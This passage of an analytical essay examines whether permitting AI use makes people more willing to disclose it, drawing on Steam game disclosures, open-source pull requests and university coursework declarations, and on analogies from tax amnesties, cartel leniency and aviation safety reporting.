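Most games take far longer than a month to make, so many of the developers who disclosed AI content in February had probably produced it while Valve was still refusing such games. Some may have intended to hide it. Others may have waited for the rule to change before releasing their games, in which case permission led more people to use AI openly without making any secret user more honest.

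The increase from 1% to 7% also can't show the effect of permission alone, because Valve introduced the disclosure form at the same time. Before 2024, even honest developers had no field in which to disclose AI use. The 1% comes entirely from developers who later added a disclosure to an older game. To separate the two effects, Valve would have had to offer the form while still refusing AI content, or permit the content for a while without asking about it.

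The older games provide only weak evidence. Their developers could disclose AI use once the form existed, and only about 1% did. If AI use in late 2023 was already close to the 7% of February 2024, most of the developers who had used it did not disclose it even after Valve lifted the ban. But Valve may have kept nearly all games made with AI off Steam by refusing them, in which case few developers had anything to disclose.

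The later rise to a third probably reflects more AI use as well as more disclosure. Before the change, about 13 releases a month had an AI disclosure and roughly 1,030 did not. Those figures later grew to about 530 and 1,320. If developers had only become more open about AI they already used, releases without a disclosure should have fallen. Nobody knows how many of those 1,320 games contain AI content, so fragwyz's count can't be used to calculate a disclosure rate.

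Some developers clearly disclosed their AI use late. Using archived store pages, fragwyz found that 22% of the AI games with significant revenue had added their disclosure after release, one of them 20 months later. These late additions cluster around January 2026, when Valve rewrote its policy. A few developers may have added AI content in an update or released their game before the disclosure form existed, but the timing suggests that many of the others were responding to the new policy. The 22% excludes developers who used AI and never disclosed it.

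Game developers have a commercial reason not to disclose AI use. Games with a disclosure are only about 55% as likely as other games to reach 100 reviews, a sign of modest success. Players may be avoiding the label, or the games may be worse because AI makes it easier to release a game with little effort.

The wording of the disclosures varies with what developers have at stake. fragwyz compared 138 successful AI games with 400 randomly chosen ones that had sold poorly. In the successful group, 59% of disclosures played down the role of AI with words such as "assist" or "supplementary", compared with 41% in the other group. Many of the unsuccessful games had only a single short line, such as one saying that the game contains some AI-generated paintings. Players can't tell from the store page whether the successful studios used AI less or described their use more carefully.

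### Software projects that ask about AI

Some open-source projects ask contributors about AI use, but in a way that is easy to ignore. Contributors propose changes through "pull requests", which maintainers review before accepting. Many projects provide a template for the description, and some templates ask whether the contributor used AI. Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, counted the disclosures in 8 widely used scientific projects and 11 quantum computing projects. They first removed the template's own text so that they wouldn't count its question about AI as a disclosure.

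All eight mainstream projects ask contributors to disclose AI use. In the median project, 4.56% of pull requests from January to September 2026 contained a disclosure. Only three of the eleven quantum projects ask for disclosure, and the median for that group was 0.43%. The requests may explain the difference, but the two groups also attract different contributors, and Li and colleagues found more variation within each group than between them.

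We can't tell from these figures how honest contributors were without knowing how many of them used AI. If half of the pull requests in a project involved AI, 4.56% would mean that about one in eleven AI users disclosed it. If only a tenth did, it would mean that almost half disclosed it. A share as low as a tenth is hard to believe. Li and colleagues analysed a survey of the quantum software community in which 715 of the 917 people who answered the question used AI for quantum tasks. Some used it only to read papers or learn concepts, but AI help with code was also common.

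A few people can also account for most of a project's disclosures. In one project, half of the changes recorded in 2026 carried an AI disclosure, and a single maintainer wrote 1,107 of these 1,145 disclosed changes. The 50% rate therefore mostly reflects one person's openness and doesn't show that the project persuaded its contributors in general to disclose.

When contributors don't disclose AI use in a pull request, they make more work for reviewers. After a 2026 hackathon for quantum software, maintainers described spending time working out how contributors had used AI, even when the contribution was otherwise acceptable. But when Li and colleagues grouped the written comments from nine maintainers and sixteen contributors, only one maintainer and one contributor had raised disclosure. Maintainers more often mentioned human oversight and the burden of review.

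The way an institution asks about AI use may affect disclosure as much as whether it permits AI. A contributor to an open-source project that accepts AI can delete the template's question about it before submitting and say nothing false. Steam also accepts AI, but developers must complete a form that asks about AI content, so concealing it means giving a false answer to the company that decides whether to sell their game.

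## Whether students declare AI use when coursework rules allow it

Many universities now ask students to declare on a coursework form whether they used AI and how. Students who declare it are telling the person who will mark their work, while leaving the form blank carries little risk because lecturers can rarely prove that AI was involved.

### Two sections of one course

*Allowing Generative AI in Class* (Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield, 2025) compared two sections of an antitrust economics course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Both had the same instructor, homework and exams. The 29 students in the afternoon section could use AI, for example to brainstorm or revise, and half of their first lecture covered how to use it well. They had to attribute AI-generated text, for instance with a coloured font or a short statement. The instructor forbade the 28 students in the morning section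 to use AI and gave them advice on studying without it.

Rojas and colleagues do not report how many students disclosed AI use or any check on those disclosures, although their study looks like an ideal test. They surveyed both sections twice but asked mostly about AI use in other courses, and did not ask students in the morning section whether they had used AI in the course that banned it.

Midway through the semester, about a third of the students under the ban said they never used AI in their other courses, compared with about a tenth of those allowed to use it. The ban may have discouraged students under it from using AI elsewhere, or from admitting it to an instructor who called it cheating. By the end of the semester, the two sections reported using AI about equally often, but students in the AI section spent longer on it. Roughly half of them reported 15 to 30 minutes per assignment,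 compared with a quarter of those under the ban.

Homework scores were high in both sections, and Rojas and colleagues think students probably used AI on homework regardless of the policy. Some students in the morning section may not have thought they were breaking a rule. Their syllabus called it cheating to use AI "as a substitute for your authentic intellectual and creative work", which a student could take to allow a grammar check.

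The sample was also small. If 20 students in each section had used AI, the study could have reliably detected only a difference of at least about 40 percentage points in their disclosure rates. The instructor chose which section got which rule, and half of the morning students had transferred from another college, compared with a quarter of the afternoon students. The afternoon section also received permission, training and a duty to disclose together, so even a large difference could have come from the training.

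### The blank forms at King's

King's Business School in London added a mandatory AI declaration to its coursework coversheet. Chahna Gonsalves, who teaches marketing there, studied how students responded. According to *Structuring Transparency* (2026), 74% did not complete the declaration. In interviews, students cited fear of academic consequences, ambiguous guidelines, inconsistent enforcement and peer influence, and said that filling in the form felt like admitting plagiarism.

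The 74% non-declaration figure is the main counterexample to the idea that students will be open about AI use once the rules let them declare it. Its strength depends on which students were counted. *Structuring Transparency* describes it as a share of all students, some of whom may have left the form blank because they hadn't used AI. Kohli, in *Disclosure or Disarray?*, describes it as a share of the students who had used AI, which would mean that 26% of them disclosed it.

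If the 74% covers all students, the disclosure rate among AI users could be much higher. Assuming everyone who completed the form had used AI, 39% of users declared it if two-thirds of students had used it for that coursework, and 87% did if only 30% had. The interviews make the highest figures hard to believe, but they can't show how many of the blank forms came from users.

Students also had little reason to fear being caught. Gonsalves told Kohli that there is still "no real mechanism to verify disclosure" and no compelling incentive to be truthful. King's College London had decided not to switch on the AI detection score in Turnitin, its plagiarism software, because of concerns about false positives, according to its *King’s guidance on generative AI for teaching, assessment and feedback*. In the model of the choice to disclose, the probability of being caught, p, was therefore close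 to 0, and even a mild worry about marks would have been enough to stop a student from disclosing AI use.

The King's study had no comparison group of students under a ban. If the same form had produced almost no declarations under a ban, the 26% disclosure rate would be an improvement. The study therefore shows that requiring students to complete a form doesn't ensure disclosure, but permitting AI use may still increase it.

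### Later declarations

Gonsalves describes the declaration as an exploratory step from around 2023, when the school knew little about how students used AI. Students might be more open now that such forms are common, but there is little later evidence, and most of it is discouraging. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026), a review of university policies, cites a survey at the University of São Paulo's law faculty in which 71% of 94 respondents said they don't indicate AI use in their work. Some of that 71% may not have used AI or may not have been required to declare it.

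*Designing for Honest AI Use* (2026), a talk given at Virginia Tech, describes four graduate courses in which a lecturer allowed AI use but required students to disclose it. The lecturer stated the rule in the syllabus, kept reminding students of it, and gave them a checklist for recording AI use at each stage of their work. Some students used the checklist as intended. Others still concealed their AI use or broke the course's rules, and some of these cases led to misconduct referrals. The talk's abstract gives no numbers, but it suggests that a clear rule and a good checklist don't persuade every student to disclose AI use.

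Students who declare AI use mostly mention modest uses. Maguire, English and Cao (2025), in *Themes in the declared use of generative artificial intelligence*, studied a cyber security assessment that allowed AI use if students declared and explained it. According to the summary in *Structuring Transparency*, many students described editing and proofreading, and few explained how AI had influenced their reasoning. In two management courses covered by LSE's *Analytical Report AI Use in Assessment in Management Courses*, the main declared uses were searching for literature or ideas, proofreading, and checking grammar and spelling.

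These lists may be accurate, but students also seem to leave out some permitted uses. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly assigned 210 students at Middlebury College in Vermont to study a topic and write an essay with AI either allowed or forbidden. Students who could use AI got a ChatGPT account whose logs the researchers could read. When asked roughly a week later, these students reported less drafting and editing with AI than the logs showed.

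Contractor and Reyes conclude that students underreport uses related to generating text. No course mark depended on their answers, so declarations on real coursework might omit even more. Forgetfulness could explain some of the underreporting, since the students also underreported having ChatGPT explain concepts, which few people would be ashamed of (44%, compared with 57% in the logs).

Reiter and colleagues (2025) surveyed university students using a method designed to reduce the pressure to give a respectable answer. They estimated that 69% had used AI for university tasks and 16% had used it in an exam or assignment without indicating it. By these estimates, most students who use AI have never concealed it in assessed work.

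This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result from King's. Many students use chatbots only to study, so they have nothing to declare. Among those who use AI in an assignment, the share who don't declare it could still be high.

### Why an honest declaration feels risky

For *Wording Matters*, Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 students and 20 teachers in the United States about nine rules from the AI policies of 101 universities. Of those universities, 96 had a rule requiring disclosure, and 77 had one calling it dishonest to pass off AI content as your own. Discussing the second rule, one student said, "I pretend that I generate everything by myself." The student expected instructors to think anyone who disclosed AI use was lazy and to give them a lower score.

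Another student remembered an instructor who encouraged AI use and asked only for correct citations. Mehreen and colleagues write that this acceptance made acknowledging AI feel normal. They argue that students are encouraged to be open about AI use when rules stress responsibility for the result, and to hide it when rules stress dishonesty. That is plausible, but they didn't measure whether students disclosed more under either wording. Instructors who encourage AI use also differ from those who warn against it in ways other than how they word their rules.

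Some students preferred not to know the rule. One avoided asking for permission because "I don't want to find out that I'm not supposed to be using it". Not asking makes staying silent about AI use feel less like lying. Unlike freelancers who honestly misread a partial rule, this student chose to stay uncertain, and a clearer rule would remove that excuse.

Students may overestimate how much a declaration will lower their marks. LSE found no statistically significant difference in grades between students who declared AI use and those who didn't. But this comparison could hide a penalty if AI improved the work by about as much as the declaration lowered its mark. A university could measure any penalty by giving markers identical essays with and without a declaration.

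If lecturers mark declared AI use more harshly, they penalise the students who tell the truth. Times Higher Education's *Four common arguments acknowledging AI use and why they are wrong* warns that this risks "punishing honesty, rewarding deception". It points out that many universities already combine supervised assessments that forbid AI with open ones that permit it, so acknowledgements add little. But dropping acknowledgements, as has been proposed for most AI use in journal papers, would leave lecturers knowing less about how students use AI.

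Many students nonetheless support a duty to declare. In *Exploring Student Perception on Gen AI Adoption in Higher Education* (2026), 46.1% agreed that students should have to declare AI-generated content, and 18.9% disagreed. The study suggests that students see a declaration as protection against accusations of misconduct. It also warns that students who use AI within the rules are the most likely to declare it, while those who misuse it may be the least willing. If so, most declarations would describe permitted use.

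Students are more open about their AI use when teachers are absent. For *Participatory, not Punitive*, Seki, Vijay and Kotturi (2026) ran workshops in which graduate design students wrote their own AI policies without faculty present. The students gradually revealed when and why they had used AI against course rules. They found chat logs tedious to share and wanted to submit a summary of two or three sentences instead. But several of the teachers who spoke to Mehreen and colleagues found short statements uninformative, and one said "it's just not enough to say I use the tool". A more detailed form would give teachers better information, but students would have to do more work and disclose more.

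Students may fail to declare AI use for reasons other than fear. Loughborough University's *Disclosure Will Fail If AI Use Feels Like Confession* (2026) argues that mockery of AI users discourages disclosure, but concedes that students may also misunderstand the requirement, forget it, or deliberately hide something they shouldn't have done. Many students also don't know how to cite AI properly; in the Middlebury survey by Contractor and Reyes, only 31.4% said they did.

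### What students say they would do under a ban

The Middlebury survey, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, also asked students how likely they would be to use AI in a class under each of four policies.

| Policy in the class | Likely or extremely likely to use AI |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted use | 52.5% |
| No explicit policy | 42.2% |
| AI allowed with citation | 40.9% |
| Ban | 13.3% |

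At Middlebury, the gap between unrestricted use and a ban is 39 points. Each student rated all four policies in one question, so some may have exaggerated the differences to be consistent. Carvajal and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in Norway by showing each student one randomly chosen policy. A ban reduced intended use by 20.7 points among men and 37.2 points among women, which suggests the effect is real, though perhaps smaller than at Middlebury.

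Requiring students to cite AI reduces their intended use of it by nearly 12 points compared with allowing unrestricted use. Some students apparently choose not to use AI because they don't want to acknowledge it or go to the trouble of citing it. Their choice leaves less AI use to hide but doesn't increase disclosure.

These answers allow a rough comparison of hidden use. If 13.3% of students use AI under a ban and none of them admits it, while 40.9% use it when they have to cite it, permission reduces hidden use only when more than 67% of the users disclose. At a disclosure rate of 26%, the lower reading of the King's result, about 30 in every 100 students would be hidden users, more than twice as many as under the ban.

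However, students may be reluctant to tell a survey that they would break a ban. If twice as many would use AI under a ban as say they would, permission would need a disclosure rate of only 35%, which is below 39%, one of the possible figures for King's. The comparison between the two rules therefore depends heavily on how truthfully students answer questions about bans.

The same problem affects a survey of more than 6,000 students at British universities. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports that 67% of students who used AI in their studies said they would not use it for an assessment if told not to. Among habitual users, 5.2% admitted using it most of the time or always when they knew it wasn't allowed. The researchers, from Edinburgh Napier University and elsewhere, conclude that most students who use AI are honest most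 of the time.

Students who obey bans will deny using AI where it is banned, but so will students who break bans and want to look honest. The 33% of users who didn't deny it is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate of how many break the rules. Multiplying that figure by the almost threefold ratio from Nguyen and Goto's list experiment in Vietnam would make nearly every user a rule-breaker. That is surely too high, since a ratio from one country in 2023 needn't hold in Britain in 2026, but it shows how much rule-breaking the denials could conceal.

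Even truthful denials of AI use are not evidence about disclosure. Suppose 67 of 100 AI users stop when a lecturer bans AI, and the other 33 continue in secret. The disclosure rate among those still using it is zero, even though the 67 who stopped broke no rule and hid nothing.

Students also openly describe breaking bans when an interviewer promises not to tell their instructors. One told Mehreen and colleagues that they had used AI in a course that prohibited it but had made sure "it was still all my own". Someone who thinks this way could sincerely call themselves honest in a survey.

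### Whether permission weakens other rules

Contractor and Reyes also observed what students did after working under each rule, in an experiment where two supervisors watched each computer room. Almost nobody used AI when it was forbidden, while about 69% of the other group did. A ban can work in a supervised room, but students write most coursework elsewhere.

All the students then took a short test that banned AI and any other outside help. Those who had been free to use AI while studying broke this rule more often.

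| Rule-breaking in the test | AI forbidden while studying | Increase when AI was allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by a supervisor | 2.9% | 5.7 points |
| Admitted it in a survey | 2.0% | 8.6 points |
| Either | 5.0% | 12.6 points |

Contractor and Reyes suggest that exposure to AI may erode compliance with rules against it. Their study is some of the best evidence for the concern that permitted use leads to forbidden use, because it randomly assigned which students could use AI. However, convenience might also explain the result. The researchers had opened a logged-in ChatGPT tab on the computers of the students who could use AI, while the others had only Google, Wikipedia and the library's website. Students who are allowed to use AI for homework don't usually have a chatbot already open in front of them during an exam.

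More students in the AI group admitted breaking the rule, but that doesn't mean rule-breakers in that group were more candid. Adding the increases to the baseline figures gives about 8.6% who were caught, 10.6% who admitted it and 17.6% who were caught, admitted it or both. About 1.6% were therefore caught and also admitted it, which is fewer than one in five of the students caught by a supervisor. In the other group there was essentially no overlap. These shares amount to a handful of students, too few to compare candour under the two rules.

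### Consistent rules and trust

A lecturer's reputation for fairness may matter more than what the rule allows. Student Voice AI's *Consistent GenAI governance is associated with student trust and disclosure* describes a study by Wanqing Xia and Wei Wei (2026), who followed 739 students in 25 courses over four rounds of data collection. They measured how clear each AI policy was and how consistently the course applied it.

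Consistent practice was a more reliable predictor than a clear policy of whether students thought the procedures were fair. Students who thought the procedures were fair trusted the course more, and trust was associated with both disclosure and concealment. Once Xia and Wei accounted for trust, the association between perceived fairness and disclosure was not statistically significant.

This pattern fits the idea that consistency creates trust, which makes students more open. It could also arise because students who hide AI use come to distrust the people checking for it. Another possibility is that good lecturers tend to be both consistent and easy to talk to, and students declare AI use because the lecturer is approachable. Training a less approachable colleague to be consistent would then change little. Following the same students over time helps show what came first, but it can't rule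 out a common cause like this. To do that, a university would have to choose at random which courses get help applying their rules, then count declarations in each group.

If the link is causal, it gives only limited support for permitting AI use, because a lecturer can also enforce a ban consistently. A permissive policy could also lose students' trust if one marker ignores declarations while another deducts marks for them.

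### Honour codes and punishment

For *Academic Dishonesty* (1993), Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño surveyed more than 6,000 students at 31 American colleges, some of which had honour codes. Under a typical code, students pledge not to cheat and help to judge those who do. Students reported less cheating at colleges with codes, but how much they thought their peers cheated predicted their own behaviour even better than whether their college had a code.

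Honour codes forbid cheating, often with severe penalties, so this evidence suggests that students can work honestly under a strict rule if they feel the rule is theirs. It doesn't show that students who cheat under a code are more likely to confess. The survey measured admitted cheating, and students at a college where the code is a source of pride may be more reluctant to admit that they cheated. They may also have chosen the college because they liked the code. A pledge not to use AI could fail where most students believe that everyone else uses it, as the undergraduates surveyed at the University of Chicago did.

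Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee measured lying directly in *A Punitive Environment Fosters Children's Dishonesty* (2011). They tested 84 three- and four-year-olds at two West African schools, one of which used harsh physical punishment. An experimenter told each child not to peek at a toy, left the room, and later asked whether the child had peeked. Most children at both schools peeked, but those from the punitive school were more likely to lie about it and better at keeping up the lie when questioned further.

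Parents had chosen the schools, so the families may have differed in other ways. Four-year-olds who fear a beating are also a poor guide to how students who fear a lower mark will behave. At both schools, the experimenter forbade peeking. The schools differed in how harshly adults punished children, not in how much they allowed, so the result is better evidence for milder sanctions, such as an amnesty under a ban, than for limited permission.

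## Whether tax amnesties and leniency draw out hidden conduct

Governments have offered far more people milder sanctions for confessing than any school has. Many let people who hid income from the tax authorities pay a reduced penalty if they come forward. An offer that lasts a few months is usually called an amnesty, and a longer one is usually called a voluntary disclosure programme. Here, "amnesty" covers both.

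This evidence applies only partly to AI rules, because evasion stays illegal and only S, the sanction for confessing, falls. Tax amnesties can show whether people confess more when the penalty for confessing is lower, but not whether students become more honest about using AI when they are allowed to use it for polishing. Governments may also be able to obtain a tax evader's bank records years later, whereas lecturers can rarely obtain a student's chats.

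### How the American offshore programme worked

For decades, Americans could hide money in foreign banks at little risk, because secrecy laws kept the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from seeing their accounts. In 2008, after a former employee of the Swiss bank UBS revealed that it was helping clients evade tax, the US government demanded details of its 52,000 American customers. It eventually got 4,450 names. In March 2009, in the middle of this crackdown, the IRS opened a seven-month programme for evaders who wanted to confess before it found them. Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2018), in *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, describe the steps:

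1. The evader wrote to the IRS, giving their identity and details of their foreign accounts. People already under investigation could not take part.
2. Once the IRS had cleared them, they submitted accurate tax returns for the previous six years and named the banks and go-betweens they had used.
3. They paid the missing tax with interest, a penalty of 20% of that tax, and another penalty of 20% of the value of the hidden assets.
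4. In return, they escaped criminal prosecution and the usual civil penalty for deliberately hiding an account, which was $100,000 or half the balance, whichever was greater, for each violation.

Confessing was therefore expensive. A hypothetical evader with $1 million abroad who had avoided $9,000 of tax in each of the six years would owe $264,800 after confessing, ignoring interest: $54,000 in tax, a $10,800 penalty on that tax and a $200,000 penalty on the assets. If they stayed silent and the IRS caught them, they would owe about $565,000 if it counted one violation and over $3 million if it counted six. Confessing would cost less on average if the chance of being caught was above 47% in the first case, or about 9% in the second. Fear of prison would lower both thresholds.

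Evaders could also start declaring the account and its income without mentioning earlier years, which Johannesen and colleagues call quiet disclosure. This avoided the back taxes and penalties but left evaders open to prosecution if the IRS looked into their past. A quiet discloser resembles a heavy AI user who admits only to using it for polishing, since both truthfully report what is allowed and conceal the violation.

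About 15,000 people entered the programme in 2009, and 45,000 had used it or its successors by 2014. To estimate how many disclosed quietly, Johannesen and colleagues counted people who filed the yearly form for foreign accounts for the first time. Including programme participants, they found about 40,000 new disclosers a year from 2005 to 2008 and 90,000 in 2009. This suggests the crackdown and the programme together led about 50,000 more people to disclose, about 35,000 of whom never entered the programme.

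Many of the 35,000 had probably been evading tax, since first-time filers outside the programme reported about 63% more capital income after filing, compared with people who had been declaring foreign accounts for years. Others may have paid their taxes all along and only just heard about the form. In 2009, about 7,000 people outside the programme corrected their account forms for earlier years, up from around 1,000 a year before. Most of the people who came forward therefore started reporting their accounts without admitting to past evasion.

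Making a full confession through the programme seems to have appealed mostly to people who thought the IRS was about to find them. Around 45% of participants disclosed a Swiss account, compared with less than 10% of the people who came forward quietly. About 10% of the quiet disclosers reported an account in the Cayman Islands, which the crackdown did not target, compared with almost none of the participants. But Johannesen and colleagues studied the offer and the threat together, so they can't say how many people would have come forward with only one of them.

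### Argentina's 2016 amnesty

Argentina held amnesties in 2009 and 2013–15 that revealed assets worth only 0.5–1.3% of GDP. In the next amnesty, from August 2016 to March 2017, about 255,000 people and firms disclosed $117 billion, or 21% of GDP. Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo (2025) try to explain the difference in *Revealing 21% of GDP in Hidden Assets*.

People disclosed many foreign assets even though the highest penalty had risen to 15% of the assets, from 8% in 2009 and nothing in 2013–15. But the risk of exposure seemed much greater. Argentina had recently agreed to exchange bank information with countries where its citizens kept money, including Switzerland and Uruguay. The Panama Papers, a leak from a law firm that set up offshore companies, had also just been in the news. Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo think the information agreements were probably the most important reason for the large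 number of disclosures.

They also point out that most of the disclosed foreign shares and bank deposits were in countries with new or pending agreements. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since Argentines may have kept most of their money in those countries anyway.

Several other things changed at the same time. Wealthy Argentines had more confidence in the new pro-business government, which promised to phase out the wealth tax. The government said the penalties would pay for pensions, advertised the amnesty heavily and released an app that calculated what people would owe. Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo can't isolate the effect of any of these changes.

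The information agreements can't explain all the disclosures. People disclosed domestic assets worth more than 3% of GDP, although enforcement at home hadn't changed, and foreign property worth another 2%, which the agreements didn't cover. Together these make up about a quarter of the total, and either one is larger than everything disclosed in 2009 or 2013–15. Some owners may have feared exposure in general, but trust in the government and the easier procedure probably mattered too.

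The threat was also mostly perceived. Foreign banks did not start sharing information under the new agreements until 2018, and Argentina made little use of it in the following years. Such a threat might not work a second time, because evaders who ignored the warnings have learned that little happened to them.

People who did confess were worse off than they had expected. In December 2018 the government abandoned its promise to abolish the wealth tax, and the next government charged up to 2.25% on foreign assets from 2019. Those who had declared their assets could no longer easily hide them. Similarly, if a lecturer promised that confessing would have no consequences but then checked confessors' later essays more closely than anyone else's, students would remember this at the next amnesty.

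### What a threat adds when the offer stays the same

In some countries, the risk of detection rose while the offer of leniency stayed in place. According to Langenmayr's *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* (2015), Switzerland has let first-time evaders come forward without a penalty since 2010. Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo cite research showing that participation rose significantly after the country adopted automatic information exchange in 2017. Voluntary disclosures also rose substantially in Denmark when it adopted the same system. The greater risk of detection probably caused much of the increase, although news about information exchange may also have reminded evaders that they could come forward.

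*Toward an Understanding of Tax Amnesties* (Gil, Holz and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in the Dominican Republic that separated the effect of threats from that of reminders. The experiment randomly assigned 125,450 people and firms that owed tax to five groups. All could join the same amnesty, which let them settle their known debts at a 30% discount and also declare debts that the tax authority didn't know about. The authority sent a control group no message and a second group a reminder with instructions. The other three groups got the reminder plus either an appeal to help the country through the pandemic, a statement that this was the last chance of a discount, or a warning that failure to pay could lead to prison.

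| Message | Joined the amnesty | Paid more than their known debt | Average payment above known debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 8.7% | $659 |
| Reminder only | 19.3% | 9.2% | $571 |
| Appeal to help the country | 19.0% | 9.2% | $701 |
| Last chance | 19.4% | 9.5% | $634 |
| Prison warning | 19.7% | 9.5% | $934 |

Gil and colleagues count any payment above the known debt as disclosure of hidden debt. By that measure, the prison warning increased the amount disclosed by about 42%, while the other messages made no clear difference. The averages cover everyone who received a message, including those who paid nothing.

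The threat was no better than the last-chance message at getting more people to disclose something, but it brought in more money, either because people confessed more fully or because those with more to confess came forward. An institution that counted only confessions would have missed this difference.

None of the messages persuaded most debtors to join the amnesty. Four in five of those who read that they could go to prison still didn't join, and many of them may not have believed the threat or had the money to pay. The experiment also couldn't measure the effect of the amnesty itself, because the control group could join it too.

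### Whether people break rules because they expect leniency

An amnesty can produce more confessions and still increase hidden conduct if it makes breaking the rule safer. Langenmayr models how a permanent offer could do this. When people evade tax, they don't know how likely the authorities are to catch them. Later, a whistle-blower may give the authorities a list of bank customers. With a permanent offer, evaders can stay silent unless there is a leak, and then confess before the authorities reach their names.

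Suppose someone owes 100 in tax and would pay 300 if the authorities caught them. There is a 20% chance of a leak, which would raise the chance of discovery from 10% to 60%. Without an amnesty, the expected cost of evasion is

0.2 × 0.6 × 300 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 300 = 60.

If the government always lets evaders settle for 120, they will do so after a leak, and the expected cost is

0.2 × 120 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 300 = 48.

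The amnesty raises the average saving from evasion from 40 to 52. Someone whose guilt about evading would feel as bad as losing 45 therefore pays the tax without an amnesty but evades with one.

The standing amnesty for students described earlier had almost no such effect, because the chance of discovery was assumed to be fixed. Students who could wait to see whether the university bought a better detector would have the same advantage as the tax evaders.

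A one-off tax amnesty can encourage later violations if people expect another, although it can't have encouraged the ones it forgives if nobody expected it. *Tax Amnesties and Tax Revenues* (Alm and Beck, 1990), a theoretical analysis, found that an amnesty can reduce compliance if taxpayers expect another with lax enforcement, but can increase it if they expect tougher enforcement. In the laboratory experiments in *Amazing Grace* (Alm, McKee and Beck, 1990), compliance was higher after an amnesty combined with tougher enforcement than after tougher enforcement alone. This supports using the two together, although the participants didn't risk prison.

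Langenmayr used the 2009 American programme to test how leniency affects evasion. The test compares American deposits in offshore centres such as the Bahamas and Singapore with those of a "synthetic" United States, a weighted mix of other countries (77% Canada) whose deposits had followed a similar path before 2009. After the programme began, American deposits fell less than those of the mix, and Langenmayr concludes that the programme increased evasion.

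Deposits may instead have risen because Americans moved money out of Switzerland, the main target of the crackdown, which is not among the offshore centres in the data. A transfer from Zurich to Singapore, for example, would raise deposits in the data even if nobody new was evading tax. Johannesen and colleagues cite several studies in which evaders responded to enforcement by moving assets to less cooperative havens. The euro crisis may also have reduced deposits from the European countries in the data. And the programme was temporary, so the test only works if Americans took it as a sign of more leniency to come. The IRS did open another programme in 2011 and an open-ended one in 2012.

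The last-chance message in the Dominican Republic is better evidence that people wait for the next amnesty. The country had already held amnesties in 2001, 2007 and 2012. Among the largest employers, about 45% of the control group joined, and telling employers there would be no more discounts raised this by around 5 percentage points, about as much as the prison warning did. But a government can't expect people to believe this message if it keeps repeating it. Argentina has held six amnesties since 1983, including one in 2024. The big response in 2016 shows that a history of amnesties doesn't always stop people from coming forward, though that history may be one reason they hid so much in the first place.

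Leniency could be worthwhile even if it increases evasion somewhat. Langenmayr surveyed German tax offices and estimated that assessing a case took 6.5 working days on average after a voluntary disclosure and 56 days without one. The World Economic Forum's *Do tax evaders really blow the whistle on themselves?* (2015) therefore recommends voluntary disclosure if the main aim is to maximise revenue after administrative costs. A university would also save time on investigations, but it has other aims. For a student, the closest equivalent to paying back taxes is rewriting the essay without AI.

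### When accomplices might confess first

Leniency for cartels, groups of firms that secretly fix prices, works differently because the firms can expose one another. In the United States, the first firm to confess can escape prosecution, while the others still face fines and their managers may go to prison. Each firm therefore has to worry about its partners as well as the authorities.

*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) studied cartel cases before and after the Justice Department made its leniency programme more generous in 1993. The number of cartels discovered rose around the time of the change and then fell below its earlier level. We would expect this pattern if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then deterred new ones. Since nobody can count undiscovered cartels, the later fall could also mean that firms became better at hiding them, but the early rise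 makes Miller's interpretation more plausible.

Leniency can deter cartels because a firm can't count on being the first to confess. A tax evader who is offered a permanent amnesty doesn't have to worry that someone else will confess first. Most people who secretly use AI don't either, though co-authors and students working in groups might. A conference could waive the penalty for the first co-author who reports a violation, but that would also give co-authors a reason to distrust each other.

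### Protecting pilots who report mistakes

American aviation regulators have gone further than tax authorities by waiving penalties for some people who report their own mistakes. From January 1968, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave immunity to pilots who reported nearly colliding with another aircraft. It wanted complete reports to help it work out how to prevent collisions. According to the official chronology quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), the FAA ended the policy in December 1971 because newer data had confirmed the findings of its first study.

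In 1975, the FAA offered immunity again, this time for reports of many kinds of hazard. Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008) states that the offer excluded accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. These decisions show that the FAA expected immunity to produce more reports, but they do not show how many more it produced.

Pilots now send their reports to NASA, which removes most identifying details. The FAA can't use the reports to discipline anyone. Linda Connell, who ran the system, told General Aviation News (2012) that asking people to speak openly and then prosecuting them would doom the system "from the beginning". She said the immunity gave people an incentive to report.

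Reports to NASA don't count as disclosure here because the FAA, which enforces the rules, doesn't learn who made them. A university could copy this by letting students report AI use to a separate office that removes their names. The university would learn more about how students use AI, but a lecturer marking an essay still wouldn't know whether the student had used AI to write it.

The immunity is also useful only to pilots who think the FAA might learn about their mistake another way, such as from an air traffic controller. A pilot who is sure that nobody noticed expects no penalty, and would report only to make flying safer.

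Dyer, in *Aviation Safety and Reporting System ASRS in Jeopardy*, lists the conditions for avoiding a penalty. The pilot must report within 10 days, the violation must be neither deliberate nor criminal, and a pilot can use the protection only once every five years. Even when a pilot meets these conditions, the FAA can record a violation.

These conditions reduce the problem in Langenmayr's model, even though the offer is permanent. Pilots have only 10 days to see whether the FAA is likely to find out, and they can't plan a violation and expect immunity. A lecturer who bans AI could likewise give students 10 days after each deadline to confess, so that they can't wait months to see whether detection improves.

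Excluding deliberate violations from an amnesty would make less sense for coursework, because it would shut out most students with something to hide and mainly help those who had misunderstood the rule. The lecturer could instead open the amnesty to everyone and require those who confess to rewrite the essay under supervision. A student who planned to use AI and then confess would gain little, since they would still have to write the essay themselves.

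Students would still need a reason to confess. If they were sure the lecturer could never find out, their only reason would be conscience, and staying silent would save them from writing a second essay. In the coin-toss experiment, only about one in five cheaters confessed from conscience alone.

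## Whether tolerated drug use is reported more honestly

Some governments have begun to allow drug use itself, which is closer to limited permission than a tax amnesty is. Researchers can also check what people report against urine tests.

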